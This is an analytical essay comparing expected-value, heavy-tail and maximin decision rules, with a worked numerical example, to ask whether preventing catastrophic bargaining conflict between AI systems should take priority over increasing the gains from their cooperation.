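# Worst-case and risk-averse decision rules as reasons to put preventing catastrophic AI conflict first

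## The choice between preventing AI conflict and increasing the gains from cooperation

Research on cooperation between AI systems draws on machine learning, game theory and international relations. Researchers in this field expect that powerful AI systems will have to deal with one another as well as with people. The systems will trade, divide resources, and make promises and threats, often on behalf of companies or states whose interests only partly overlap. These interactions can leave everyone better off, but they can also break down, and a breakdown between powerful enough parties could destroy a great deal.

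Some researchers hold that preventing rare, catastrophic conflict between AI systems should come before increasing the ordinary gains from their cooperation. To defend that priority, they have to weigh a small chance of an enormous loss against a modest but nearly certain benefit, not just show that catastrophes are bad. This takes a decision rule, a general procedure for ranking options whose results are uncertain. The standard rule is to pick the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Other rules put more weight on the bad outcomes, and some don't use probabilities at all, so two rules can rank the same options differently.

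### What catastrophic conflict means

Catastrophic conflict occurs when bargaining between powerful AI systems, or between the actors who use them, breaks down in a way that destroys value on a very large scale. "Bargaining" is meant broadly here, as in Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), where it covers any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, from algorithmic trading and lawsuits to diplomacy between national AI projects.

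DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), written at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), gives a simple example of how bargaining could go wrong. Two AIs want the same resource. Each can create a successor agent and bind it to demand 60% of the resource, with no way to back down. This benefits the AI that does it if the other side learns of the commitment in time, because the other side must then choose between taking 40% and fighting. But verifying a commitment takes time, and each AI might bind its successor before seeing that the other has done the same. The two demands would then add up to 120%, and neither successor could give way. Neither AI wanted a fight, and if fighting is harmful enough, both would have done better with an even split.

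DiGiovanni doubts that adding an escape clause, such as demanding 60% unless the other side turns out to have made an incompatible commitment, is enough to fix this. An AI might expect its rival to see the clause and demand more, knowing that the clause would make the AI back down. Each AI would then have a reason to leave the clause out.

In DiGiovanni's model, once both sides have locked in incompatible demands, each falls back on whatever it planned to do if bargaining failed. That could mean war, but it could also mean walking away from the resource. How bad the result is depends on this fallback and on how much damage the parties can do. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Jesse Clifton (2020) warned that the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively with the parties' capabilities. He also pointed out that the parties need not be independent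 AI agents, since people with narrow but powerful AI tools could fail in the same way.

The standard model of this situation is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. In Clifton's version both get 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets +1. If neither does, both get −10. One equilibrium of this game (a pair of strategies that neither driver can improve on alone) has each driver choosing at random. Call the chance of driving straight on *q*. Against such an opponent, swerving yields −*q* on average and driving on yields (1 − *q*) − 10*q*. The two are equal when *q* is 0.1, so both drivers go straight on, and crash, in one game out of a hundred. These payoffs are a textbook illustration and no guide to the real odds for AI systems, but they do show how a disaster can be a rare by-product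 of dealings that usually go tolerably well. (Private information and unenforceable promises are other standard explanations of why rational parties fight.)

The abilities that make this failure possible also allow new kinds of cooperation. An AI that can make credible commitments could promise to cooperate if, and only if, its counterpart has made the same promise, which removes the fear of being the only one to cooperate. Clifton observes that better ways of making credible commitments, such as enforceable contracts, seem to have brought human societies large gains from trade. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* calls for AI research that helps groups cooperate to solve their problems. Such research is valuable even if catastrophic conflict never becomes a real danger.

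One way to work on conflict itself is to make it less likely, for instance by shortening the delay in the 60% example so that each AI sees the other's commitment before making its own. But this could backfire, because Clifton notes that transparency can strengthen the incentive to make a dangerous commitment. In a game of chicken, for example, a driver has more reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen.

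The other way is to make conflict less destructive when it happens. Many safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) aim to do this. An SPI is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Clifton gives an example that builds on work by Robert Powell, a scholar of war and bargaining. Two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost each side *c*. Fighting is worth *pd* − *c* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. If both trust a simulator that reproduces these odds, they can let one simulated war decide who gets the territory. The simulation is worth *pd* to the first and (1 − *p*)*d* to the second, so each side avoids the cost of war and keeps the same chance of winning. In the 60% example, a similar arrangement would replace the fight but leave the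 clashing demands in place.

### Where the priority comes from

The argument for putting conflict first owes much to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), and in particular to Clifton's research agenda of January 2020. The agenda aims to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation among transformative AI systems, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Clifton includes destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods among these failures. CLR still describes the agenda as influential on its *Research* page, especially for its work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). In its *Summer Update 2026*, CLR calls SPIs one of the most robust levers against catastrophic AI conflict.

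The agenda is motivated by concern about s-risks, or suffering risks. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, following Althaus and Gloor (2016), defines them as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". The Center on Long-Term Risk, in an overview of its research on multi-agent systems, explains that "cosmically significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. The center's *S-risks* (2017) instead sets a fixed threshold of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering that has ever occurred on Earth.

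Catastrophic conflict and s-risks overlap but are not the same. A war between AI systems that quickly killed everyone would be a catastrophic conflict, but it might involve too little suffering to meet either definition of an s-risk. S-risks can also arise without conflict, as an unintended effect of pursuing some large-scale goal or through natural processes. The overlap is mostly in what the literature calls agential s-risks, where someone causes suffering deliberately. For example, an AI might threaten to create suffering on a vast scale to extract a concession, and then carry out the threat.

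The strength of the priority therefore depends on a person's values. CLR concedes that work on avoiding catastrophic conflict is more clearly important for people who care most about preventing very bad futures than for others who want to shape the long term. It thinks the others still have reason to care, because conflict could threaten humanity's survival or waste so many resources that civilization falls far short of what it could have achieved. It also argues, without relying on concern about suffering, that few people work on the problem and that preventing catastrophic conflict ought to be easier than preventing it and also getting everything else people want from AI. But CLR acknowledges that the best way to make progress on conflict might be to work on the more general problems of cooperation and of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend).

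None of this establishes that catastrophic conflict is likely enough to deserve priority. In the same overview, CLR says it is assuming that the chances are high enough to warrant concern, and that some very smart people disagree. Researchers who took the subject further in 2022 also assumed, without arguing for it, that expected losses were large enough to be worth thinking about. That is a reasonable way to start a research programme, but it doesn't answer a reader who doubts the assumption. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours guesses that s-risks of all kinds are much less likely than human extinction, though it also thinks that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing them, which makes their likelihood hard to know.

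### Decision rules, values and probabilities

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) often describes its work in terms of worst cases. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* says that it addresses the worst-case risks from advanced AI in order to reduce s-risks, and its *About us* page in 2026 gives addressing worst-case risks as its goal. The phrase only picks out the problems that CLR works on, and does not commit it to judging every option by its worst possible outcome. When CLR explained its choice of problems in the overview, it used the language of expected value, writing that several agential s-risks are among the largest "in expectation".

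The *About us* page also states CLR's view that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh suffering, especially extreme suffering. This is a judgement about how good or bad outcomes are, whereas a decision rule uses such judgements, usually together with probabilities, to rank options. Someone who shares CLR's view will assign a larger negative value to outcomes that contain a lot of suffering, and can still rank options by expected value. Another person might think those outcomes much less bad but still favour preventing them, because her decision rule gives bad outcomes extra weight. Both have the same priority, but an argument about ethics could change the first person's mind without changing the second's. Someone who holds CLR's view and also uses such a rule should check that she is not counting the same worry twice.

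Choosing with known probabilities also differs from choosing without them. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel knows the odds, but nobody knows the odds of catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs in this way, because there is no record of past cases from which to calculate a frequency. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), a paper by Sylvester Kollin, Clifton and others that CLR lists among its research, starts from the general difficulty of finding non-arbitrary probabilities for an action's far-future consequences. When the evidence justifies no single probability, the situation is one of deep uncertainty. A decision-maker can still calculate an expected value from a best guess, or can use a rule that works with a range of probabilities or with none. Disliking a gamble with known odds and not knowing the odds are different reasons for caution, and an argument for one does not automatically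 support the other.

An SPI makes every party better off whatever their original strategies were, so, as CLR points out, an agent can recognise it as an improvement without any probabilities about future bargaining. A funder choosing between research programmes rarely has an option that is better in every case. Her money would do more good spent on preventing conflict if conflict would otherwise happen, but on increasing the gains from cooperation if it wouldn't.

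### A worked example

Suppose this funder can pay for only one of three programmes, which all cost the same. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. All values are on one scale, where 0 is neutral.

If the funder does nothing, AI systems have a 99% chance of cooperating about as well as expected, worth +100, and a 1% chance of catastrophic conflict, worth −1,000. The gains programme raises the value of ordinary cooperation from 100 to 106 without changing the chance or harm of conflict. The prevention programme cuts the chance of conflict from 1% to 0.6%. The damage-limiting programme leaves the chance of conflict at 1% but reduces its harm from −1,000 to −600.

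| Option | Chance of conflict | Value if conflict | Value if no conflict | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 1% | −1,000 | 100 | 89 |
| Gains | 1% | −1,000 | 106 | 94.94 |
| Prevention | 0.6% | −1,000 | 100 | 93.4 |
| Damage-limiting | 1% | −600 | 100 | 93 |

With no programme, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89. The gains programme raises it to 0.99 × 106 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 94.94. Prevention raises it to 0.994 × 100 − 0.006 × 1,000 = 93.4, and damage-limiting raises it to 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 600 = 93.

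The gains programme raises the average of 89 by 5.94 points, because it adds 6 points in 99 cases out of 100. Prevention makes conflict rarer and damage-limiting makes it milder, and each adds 4 points by removing two fifths of the expected harm from conflict. Prevention adds another 0.4 because ordinary cooperation, worth +100, takes the place of each conflict avoided.

The gains programme therefore has the highest expected value, 1.54 points above prevention and 1.94 above damage-limiting. The calculation counts the catastrophe at its full −1,000, ten times the size of the ordinary good outcome. But conflict is rare in this example and the two programmes aimed at it are only partly effective, so a small benefit that almost always arrives is worth more on average.

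## Why expected value alone may put conflict first

Someone who wants to put prevention first can keep expected value as the rule and dispute the numbers in the worked example. They can argue that rare disasters account for most of the expected harm, so expected value already favours preventing them without a special rule for catastrophes.

Climate change is a real example of this. The economist Quiggin (2018), in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls outcomes "extremely unlikely" if their probability is 5% or less. Most of the risks that people insure against, such as car crashes, are extremely unlikely by that standard. He attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to the tail of the distribution. A planner who looked only at the likely cases would leave out that part of the loss.

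### How likely or how bad conflict would have to be

Call the baseline chance of conflict *p*, and suppose that the prevention programme removes two fifths of it whatever it is, just as it cut 1% to 0.6%. The gains programme then has an expected value of (1 − *p*) × 106 − 1,000*p*, or 106 − 1,106*p*. Prevention leaves a chance of 0.6*p*, so its expected value is (1 − 0.6*p*) × 100 − 600*p*, or 100 − 660*p*. The two are equal when 446*p* = 6, which makes *p* about 1.35%. Above that, prevention has the higher expected value. At a baseline of 2%, for example, it scores 86.8 against 83.88 for gains. (The damage-limiting programme overtakes gains at about 1.48% but never catches up with prevention.)

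So the ranking depends on whether the chance of conflict is 1% or 2%, and nobody can estimate it that precisely. It also depends on whether the prevention programme removes more risk when the baseline risk is higher. If the programme removed a fixed 0.4 percentage points instead of two fifths of the risk, it would add 4.4 points of expected value at any baseline, and it wouldn't beat the gains programme until the chance of conflict reached about 27%.

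A larger harm can have the same effect as a higher chance. If the baseline stays at 1%, prevention overtakes gains once conflict is worse than −1,385. The table in the example gives every conflict the same value, but real conflicts would vary, so the calculation should use their average. When a few conflicts are far worse than the rest, that average can be much worse than a typical conflict.

### How much of the harm the worst cases hold

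A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme outcomes are common enough to account for much of the average. In the standard example, the Pareto distribution, the chance of a loss larger than *x* is (*m*/*x*)^*a*, where *m* is the smallest possible loss and *a* is the tail index. A smaller *a* means a heavier tail. With *a* = 1.5, a loss larger than 2*x* is only about 2.8 times as rare as a loss larger than *x*.

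In a Pareto distribution with *a* above 1, the worst fraction *q* of cases begins at a loss of *m* × *q*^(−1/*a*). The average loss beyond any point is *a*/(*a* − 1) times the loss at that point, and the overall average is the same multiple of *m*. The worst cases' share of expected loss is *q* times their average loss, divided by the overall average, which simplifies to *q*^(1 − 1/*a*). The worst 1% therefore accounts for about 22% of expected loss when *a* is 1.5, and about 66% when *a* is 1.1.

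Another candidate is the lognormal distribution, which arises when many independent factors multiply. Its spread depends on a parameter called sigma. A case one standard deviation worse than the median is 2.7 times as bad when sigma is 1, 7.4 times as bad when sigma is 2, and 20 times as bad when sigma is 3.

In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Tobias Baumann, who writes about s-risks, proposes a test of whether extreme outcomes dominate. He ranks all possible futures by how much suffering they contain and asks what share of expected suffering comes from the worst 1% or 5%. He suggests thresholds, which he calls arbitrary, of more than 50% for the worst 1% or more than 80% for the worst 5%. He also suggests using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It would be 0 if every future contained the same amount of suffering, and it approaches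 1 as suffering concentrates in very few futures. Baumann would count 0.75 or more as dominance. For comparison, he gives estimates of 0.61 to 0.68 for global income.

| Distribution | Share in worst 1% | Share in worst 5% | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Lognormal, sigma 1 | 9% | 26% | 0.52 |
| Lognormal, sigma 2 | 37% | 64% | 0.84 |
| Lognormal, sigma 3 | 75% | 91% | 0.97 |
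| Pareto, *a* = 1.5 | 22% | 37% | 0.50 |
| Pareto, *a* = 1.1 | 66% | 76% | 0.83 |

Baumann's measures can give different results. A lognormal distribution with a sigma of 2 passes on the Gini coefficient but fails on both shares. A Pareto distribution with *a* = 1.5 has the same Gini coefficient as an exponential distribution, yet its worst 1% accounts for almost four times as much of the total. The shares are a better guide to the extremes because the Gini coefficient describes inequality across the whole range.

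Even a fairly light tail could change the ranking in the worked example. Suppose the median conflict has a value of −1,000 and the harm is lognormal with a sigma of 1. The average conflict is then about −1,650, which is past the switching point of −1,385, so prevention ranks first at the original 1% chance. With a sigma of 2, the average is about −7,400. This assumes the programme prevents enormous conflicts as effectively as smaller ones.

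### Whether future suffering has such a tail

The argument for focusing on s-risks contains a premise of this kind. DiGiovanni, following the researcher Lukas Gloor, holds that moving the future from a worst case to the median would prevent many times more suffering than moving it from the median to no suffering at all. He also assumes that a fairly small set of factors causes much of the expected suffering and that people today can influence some of them, since otherwise there would be no particular event to prevent.

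DiGiovanni gives two arguments for prioritizing s-risks over today's causes of suffering. The first is that if no s-risk occurs, future people will probably eliminate severe suffering anyway. They will have better technology, and historically, health has improved and people have come to care about more kinds of beings. Helping them eliminate suffering is then less urgent than preventing a disaster they could not reverse. (He is less sure that they would help wild animals.) The second argument applies even if today's causes of suffering persist. As far as anyone can tell, the observable universe contains very little suffering compared with what it could contain, because no civilization has yet settled space on a large scale and filled it with sentient minds. The future could therefore get worse by far more than removing present suffering could improve it.

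This account of the sizes involved is plausible, but expected value also depends on probabilities, and DiGiovanni accepts that the premise fails if the worst cases are extremely unlikely. He says they might be, because there is no direct evidence of such events and most intelligent agents want to shape the future towards goals other than suffering. But he also expects advancing technology to make vast suffering easier to cause for anyone with a reason to do so, and conflict between AIs could supply a reason even if none of them wanted suffering for its own sake.

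Baumann is more cautious about the tail of worst outcomes. Uncertainty about the size of the universe, or about whether we live in a simulation, could by itself make suffering look extremely concentrated in a few possibilities, but it has little to do with what anyone should do. He therefore sets it aside and compares possible states of civilization, described by features such as who holds power and how well they cooperate, and asks how much suffering one would expect to follow from each.

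Baumann then looks at how other kinds of harm are distributed. War casualties and damage from natural disasters both seem to have heavy tails. It is less clear whether the worst crimes cause most of the total harm from crime, and police forces spend a good part of their resources on them, but not all. He concludes that common sense supports a moderate focus on worst cases.

Baumann questions whether future suffering is more concentrated in extreme cases than the harm from wars or disasters. He grants that most futures may contain almost no suffering relative to what is physically possible, which would leave room for terrible outliers. But war casualties also span many orders of magnitude, and he isn't convinced that the expected suffering of different future states spans more than about six. Researchers have described specific ways extreme suffering could arise, including threats, but he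 thinks large-scale threats are very unlikely to materialise. He also doubts that one source dominates today's suffering, since industrial fishing and insect farming might rival factory farming, the usual candidate. He recommends that a significant fraction of resources go to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes.

Baumann's range of six orders of magnitude leaves more room for the worst futures to dominate expected suffering than his moderate conclusion suggests. He thinks a lognormal distribution is a plausible model for future suffering, since suffering may depend on many factors that multiply together. If a range of a million to one covers all but about 0.3% of futures, sigma is about 2.3 and the worst 1% holds roughly half of the expected suffering, which is right at his own threshold for dominance. If the range is only a thousand to one, sigma is about 1.15 and the worst 1% holds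 about 12%. His conclusion therefore depends on the range being a good deal narrower than six orders of magnitude, and there is little evidence about how wide it is.

A little theoretical work addresses heavy tails in AI risk specifically. Perrier's *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a model in which losses stay at zero until some property of an AI system crosses a critical threshold, then jump. Under further assumptions, the losses have a Pareto-like tail. The model is not based on data and doesn't address conflict, so it shows only that such a tail is possible.

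Even if the worst cases account for most of the expected suffering, it doesn't follow that preventing them is better than increasing the gains from cooperation. In the worked example with its original numbers, all of the expected harm comes from the worst 1% of cases, because every other case is good, yet the gains programme still has the highest expected value. DiGiovanni's comparison doesn't show that prevention is better either, because it measures only suffering. Moving from the median future to one without suffering is a different change from moving to one with great benefits. Baumann observes that his analysis applies to future value as well as to suffering, so a heavy tail of extremely good futures could favour the gains programme.

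### When the expected loss has no limit

Every distribution in the table has a finite average. A Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1 or less has no finite average, because each doubling of the loss adds at least as much to the average as the doubling before it. The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar result for climate change, which he called the dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

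Weitzman asks how much people today would give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in about two hundred years. The extra unit is worth more if future people are poor. In his model, its worth is proportional to *C*^(−*η*), where *C* is future consumption and *η* is about 2, so if consumption halves, an extra unit becomes about four times as valuable.

If the logarithm of consumption follows a normal distribution with a known spread, disasters become rare so quickly that the average worth of the extra unit is finite. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, which include few disasters or none. Allowing for the possibility that the true spread is larger than the estimate turns the normal distribution into Student's *t*-distribution, which has much fatter tails. The probability of a fall of size *y* in the logarithm of consumption then shrinks roughly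 like *y*^−(*n* + *k*), where *n* is the number of observations and *k* reflects prior knowledge, while the worth of an extra unit grows like *e*^(*ηy*). The exponential eventually exceeds any power of *y*, so the average is infinite however many observations there are.

Weitzman removes the infinity himself so that nobody dismisses this as a mathematical trick. He sets a floor under consumption that depends on how much a society would pay to reduce its chance of destruction. If he values survival at 100 times yearly consumption, a rough figure for a single human life, the floor is about 1% of present consumption. He thinks the right figure for a whole civilization is presumably much higher, and at 1,000 times the floor falls to about 0.1%. The average is then finite, but it depends heavily on the value placed on survival, which nobody knows how to set. Weitzman proves that the average grows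 without limit as that value rises.

Weitzman concludes that where losses have no known limit, expected utility by itself yields a "generalized precautionary principle", with no need for a separate dislike of unknown probabilities. Economists would call the people in his model risk-averse, but only because a loss hurts them more when they are already poor. This affects how bad each outcome is, and Weitzman still weights each outcome by its probability alone.

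William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem needs conditions that many uncertain situations don't meet. He developed the point in a draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). One condition is that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus thinks this is unrealistic, because a society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 10^−20. Such preferences are close to what philosophers call fanaticism.

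The tail also has to be fat enough. In Nordhaus's simplified version, where falls in consumption have a Pareto tail, *η* must be greater than one plus the tail index. He estimated the index from declines in output per person across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got about 4.2 for all declines of more than roughly 15% and about 2.4 for the most extreme ones. With an index of 3, *η* would have to be above 4, which is higher than economists normally find. These estimates are good evidence about national economic disasters since 1950, but weaker evidence about an unprecedented catastrophe, because Weitzman's concern is that past records leave out the worst cases.

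Weitzman (2009) answered in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* that he cared more about the basic idea than about his particular mathematics. He pointed out that the standard analysis has a similar weakness. Economists fit a damage curve to mild warming and extend it to extreme warming, where almost any curve is possible. Choosing a different curve can imply much stricter emissions cuts, even in a model without uncertainty. Nordhaus's own climate models had also used the utility function he was criticising. Nordhaus (2011) later called tail events important in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, but found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

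Expected value could put preventing conflict first even if the dismal theorem isn't true of AI. Nordhaus's 2010 draft distinguishes weak from strong tail dominance, using building codes in an earthquake zone as an example. A planner who considers only earthquakes likely to occur once a century might require buildings to stand 100 metres from a fault. Under strong dominance, the required distance grows without limit as the planner includes rarer earthquakes. Under weak dominance, rare earthquakes still make a large difference, but the distance eventually levels off. Weak dominance would be enough to put prevention first in the worked example, because the average conflict only has to be about 39% worse than −1,000.

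Nordhaus also points out, more importantly for a funder, that the dismal theorem describes how bad things could get but includes no policies. The very worst asteroids might account for most of the expected harm, but if nobody could stop them, they would have no bearing on which policy to choose. Similarly, if half of the expected harm in the worked example came from conflicts that the prevention programme couldn't affect, the programme would remove 2 points of expected harm instead of 4. Baumann likewise warns that the worst futures may be so bad partly because suffering in them is hard to prevent.

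### Where suffering-focused ethics comes in

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives suffering more weight than happiness, but the arithmetic so far does not depend on that. S-risk researchers call a value system downside-focused if, given the state of the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely. Such a view changes the values assigned to outcomes, but not the rule of maximizing expected value.

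Suppose a funder accepts every probability in the worked example but gives the suffering in a conflict 50% more weight, so that conflict counts as −1,500. With a 1% baseline chance of conflict, prevention scores 90.4, damage-limiting 90, and gains 89.94. The chance of conflict at which prevention overtakes gains falls from 1.35% to about 0.93%. She can reach this ranking without believing that the distribution of harm has a heavy tail.

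Baumann's *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* describes work on making AI systems avoid s-risks, including those from escalating conflict, and compares it with work on alignment. He calls the choice between them "mainly a normative question". That overstates the role of values in the worked example, where two funders with identical values will disagree if one puts the chance of conflict at 1% and the other at 2%. DiGiovanni gives factual beliefs a larger role, saying that on views such as classical utilitarianism, which counts happiness and suffering equally, the priority of s-risks depends on how likely one thinks they are and how good one thinks the future could be.

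Some downside-focused views go further and give extreme suffering lexical priority, which means that no amount of other good can make up for an increase in it. No finite penalty for conflict can represent such a view. Someone who holds it and expects conflict to involve extreme suffering will choose prevention over gains at any baseline chance of conflict above zero, as long as the programme reduces expected extreme suffering at all.

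## Maximin and the precautionary principle

A funder who ranks options by expected value needs a probability of conflict, and in the worked example the best option is different at 1% than at 2%. Maximin avoids this difficulty because it uses no probabilities. A funder who follows it picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

Let *v*(*a*, *s*) be the value of choosing option *a* when the world is in state *s*. The maximin rule is to choose the option whose lowest value in any state, min *v*(*a*, *s*) over all *s*, is highest. The standard early source is the statistician Abraham Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi recalls that maximin and its variants were the prevailing approach to uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s. Most theorists then moved to expected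 utility because they found that maximin often led to unacceptable decisions.

### How maximin ranks the three programmes

In the worked example, the worst outcome is −1,000 whether the funder pays for the gains programme, prevention or nothing. With the damage-limiting programme, it is −600. Maximin therefore favours the damage-limiting programme, which has the lowest expected value of the three.

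The other options all tie. Prevention makes conflict rarer but still possible, so it scores −1,000, the same as doing nothing, and would do so even if it cut the chance of conflict to one in a billion. It would have to cut the chance to exactly zero for its worst outcome to become +100, and it would then rank first.

So strict maximin is a reason to make conflict less destructive, but not a reason to make it rarer. This may surprise anyone who expects a rule about worst cases to favour preventing them. The same thing happens in a simple model of climate policy by the philosopher Lara Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*. One policy limits carbon emissions and the other doesn't. Limiting emissions makes drastic climate change less likely, but if drastic change happens anyway, the two policies turn out equally bad. A government following maximin would then have no reason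 to limit emissions. (Buchak doesn't use maximin herself. She prefers a rule that gives worse outcomes more weight without ignoring the others.)

Maximin's support for the damage-limiting programme is also fragile. The example assumes that the programme makes every conflict milder. Suppose instead that in one conflict out of a hundred the parties ignore the programme's arrangement and fight as they would have without it. The programme's expected value would fall only from 93 to 92.96, but its worst outcome would be −1,000 again, and all four options would tie under maximin. Such a failure is easy to imagine, because an arrangement like the simulated war only works if the loser accepts the result.

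Maximin also gives no weight to losses in the better outcomes. A programme that raised the value of conflict from −1,000 to −999 would rank above both prevention and gains, even if it reduced the value of ordinary cooperation from 100 to 0.

### When it makes sense to ignore probabilities

The best defenders of maximin recommend it only in special circumstances. The philosopher John Rawls used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what position they would occupy in it. He argued that they should judge each arrangement by how the worst-off person fares. But he didn't think the rule suited most decisions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out the three conditions that Rawls gave for using it:

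- The chooser can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or has very little confidence in them.
- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options could lead to outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

Each condition weakens the case for gambling. Without probabilities, the chooser can't dismiss the bad outcome as too unlikely to matter. The chooser also has little reason to pursue extra gains that are worth little, especially at the risk of an intolerable outcome. Rawls thought the argument was strongest when all three conditions hold to a high degree.

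The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a rule for public policy in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). Sunstein quotes his example, in which you either get $100 or get shot under option A, and either get $50 or get a slap on the wrist under option B. If you knew the chance of being shot was one in ten million, you might reasonably take A. If you have no idea what the chance is, it makes sense to take B and give up the extra $50.

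Gardiner adds that the feared outcome must be realistic, meaning a credible threat. Otherwise anyone could block any activity by imagining a disaster. He thinks climate change and genetically modified crops both meet his conditions. He argues that the cost of stabilizing emissions is large but manageable, especially compared with the possible damage from climate change.

Sunstein doubts that anyone should care so little about what precautions cost. Following maximin on climate change would mean spending enormous sums immediately, and he expects this to raise energy prices and push people into poverty. He also says that the example of genetically modified crops now looks badly out of date, so judgements that a precaution costs little can evidently become outdated.

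He still defends a limited use of maximin. In *Maximin* (2020) he had called the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being. But he thinks it can be sensible when regulators face a possible catastrophe and can't assign it a probability. They should then ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and how much they would lose by avoiding it. They can answer both questions with only a rough idea of how good or bad the outcomes are.

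For example, suppose one option has a best case of 10 and a worst case of −5, and another has a best case of 15 and a worst case of −6. Maximin favours the first. Sunstein thinks that choice is attractive if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if the difference is trivial and 15 is much better than 10. If two options have roughly equal worst cases, he would choose the one with a far better best case.

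If the funder can't assign a probability to conflict, Sunstein's approach favours damage-limiting over gains, because damage-limiting improves the worst case by 400 points and lowers the best case by only 6. This is the strongest argument for maximin in the worked example. But the same approach doesn't favour prevention over gains. The two have the same worst case, and gains has a slightly better best case, so if anything the funder should choose gains.

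### Whether AI conflict meets Rawls's conditions

The condition about probabilities is nearly met, since there are no past cases of AI conflict from which to calculate the odds. The legal scholar Daniel Farber makes the same point about runaway AI in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022).

But Sunstein thinks that regulators rarely face complete uncertainty, and that they can usually say at least that a probability lies within some range. Sometimes that is enough to make a decision. If the funder were confident that the chance of conflict was above 2%, for instance, she could rank prevention above gains on expected value without a more precise estimate. If her range ran from 0.1% to 5%, she would need a further rule, but it needn't be maximin. She could use maxmin expected utility, which judges each option by its lowest expected value over the probabilities in her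 range and, unlike maximin, gives credit for making conflict less likely.

People could hardly accept catastrophic conflict, but the damage-limiting programme doesn't offer an acceptable alternative, because its worst outcome, −600, is still a catastrophe. Rawls's argument is most persuasive when the cautious option guarantees something tolerable, as the slap on the wrist does in Gardiner's illustration, and none of the funder's options does that.

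The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Read literally, it fails, because the minimum that maximin guarantees is −600 and anyone would care a great deal about getting +100 instead. A more generous reading considers only what the funder gives up by choosing damage-limiting over gains, which is 6 points in the best case. Whether 6 points count as "very little" depends on what they consist of. Better cooperation between AI systems might mean somewhat cheaper goods for people who are already comfortable, or medicine and food for people who have too little of both. For the second group, these gains would go toward a secure minimum, which they don't yet have.

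Sunstein makes a similar point about AI in general, warning that eliminating its worst-case scenarios would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. That warning applies more strongly to a ban than to a grant, because a government that stopped powerful AI systems from dealing with one another would give up all 100 points of ordinary cooperation, while the funder gives up only 6. The condition is therefore easier to meet for a research budget than for a restriction on the technology.

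Someone might argue instead that the gains matter little because the future will be close to its best as long as humanity avoids catastrophe. The research organisation Forethought examines this idea in *Against Maxipok*. "Maxipok" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that people who care about the long term should prioritise reducing existential risk. Forethought argues that the principle depends on an assumption it calls Dichotomy, roughly that possible futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between. A longer paper, *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), rejects making existential risk the sole priority because many interventions could substantially improve the long-term future in other ways. Increasing the gains from cooperation might be one of them.

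Even if Dichotomy were true, it wouldn't support maximin. If every future is either very good or very bad, the priority should be to make the very bad ones less likely. The prevention programme does this, but maximin ignores probabilities, so it doesn't count this as a benefit.

A funder could also care little about the gains for ethical reasons, but those reasons belong in the values she gives the outcomes. If she thinks the extra cooperation is worth only 1 point instead of 6, she should put 1 in the table. The gains programme then has an expected value of 89.99, well below that of the other two programmes, so she would reject it without using maximin.

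Gardiner's remaining condition is that the threat be realistic. Judging whether AI conflict is a credible enough threat requires a rough estimate of its probability. Sunstein notices this puzzle, pointing out that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic must think its probability is very low. So Gardiner's rule does use probabilities, but only to decide which outcomes to consider. Near the threshold, a small difference in estimated probability can therefore determine whether a threat gets full weight or none.

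### Everyday risks

Harsanyi objects that maximin rules out risks any sensible person would take. He imagines someone in New York who is offered a tedious, badly paid job in the city and an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is dying in a plane crash, while the worst outcome of staying is a dull job. Maximin therefore favours staying, however safe the flight is and however much the person wants to go. By the same reasoning, nobody could cross a street or drive over a bridge.

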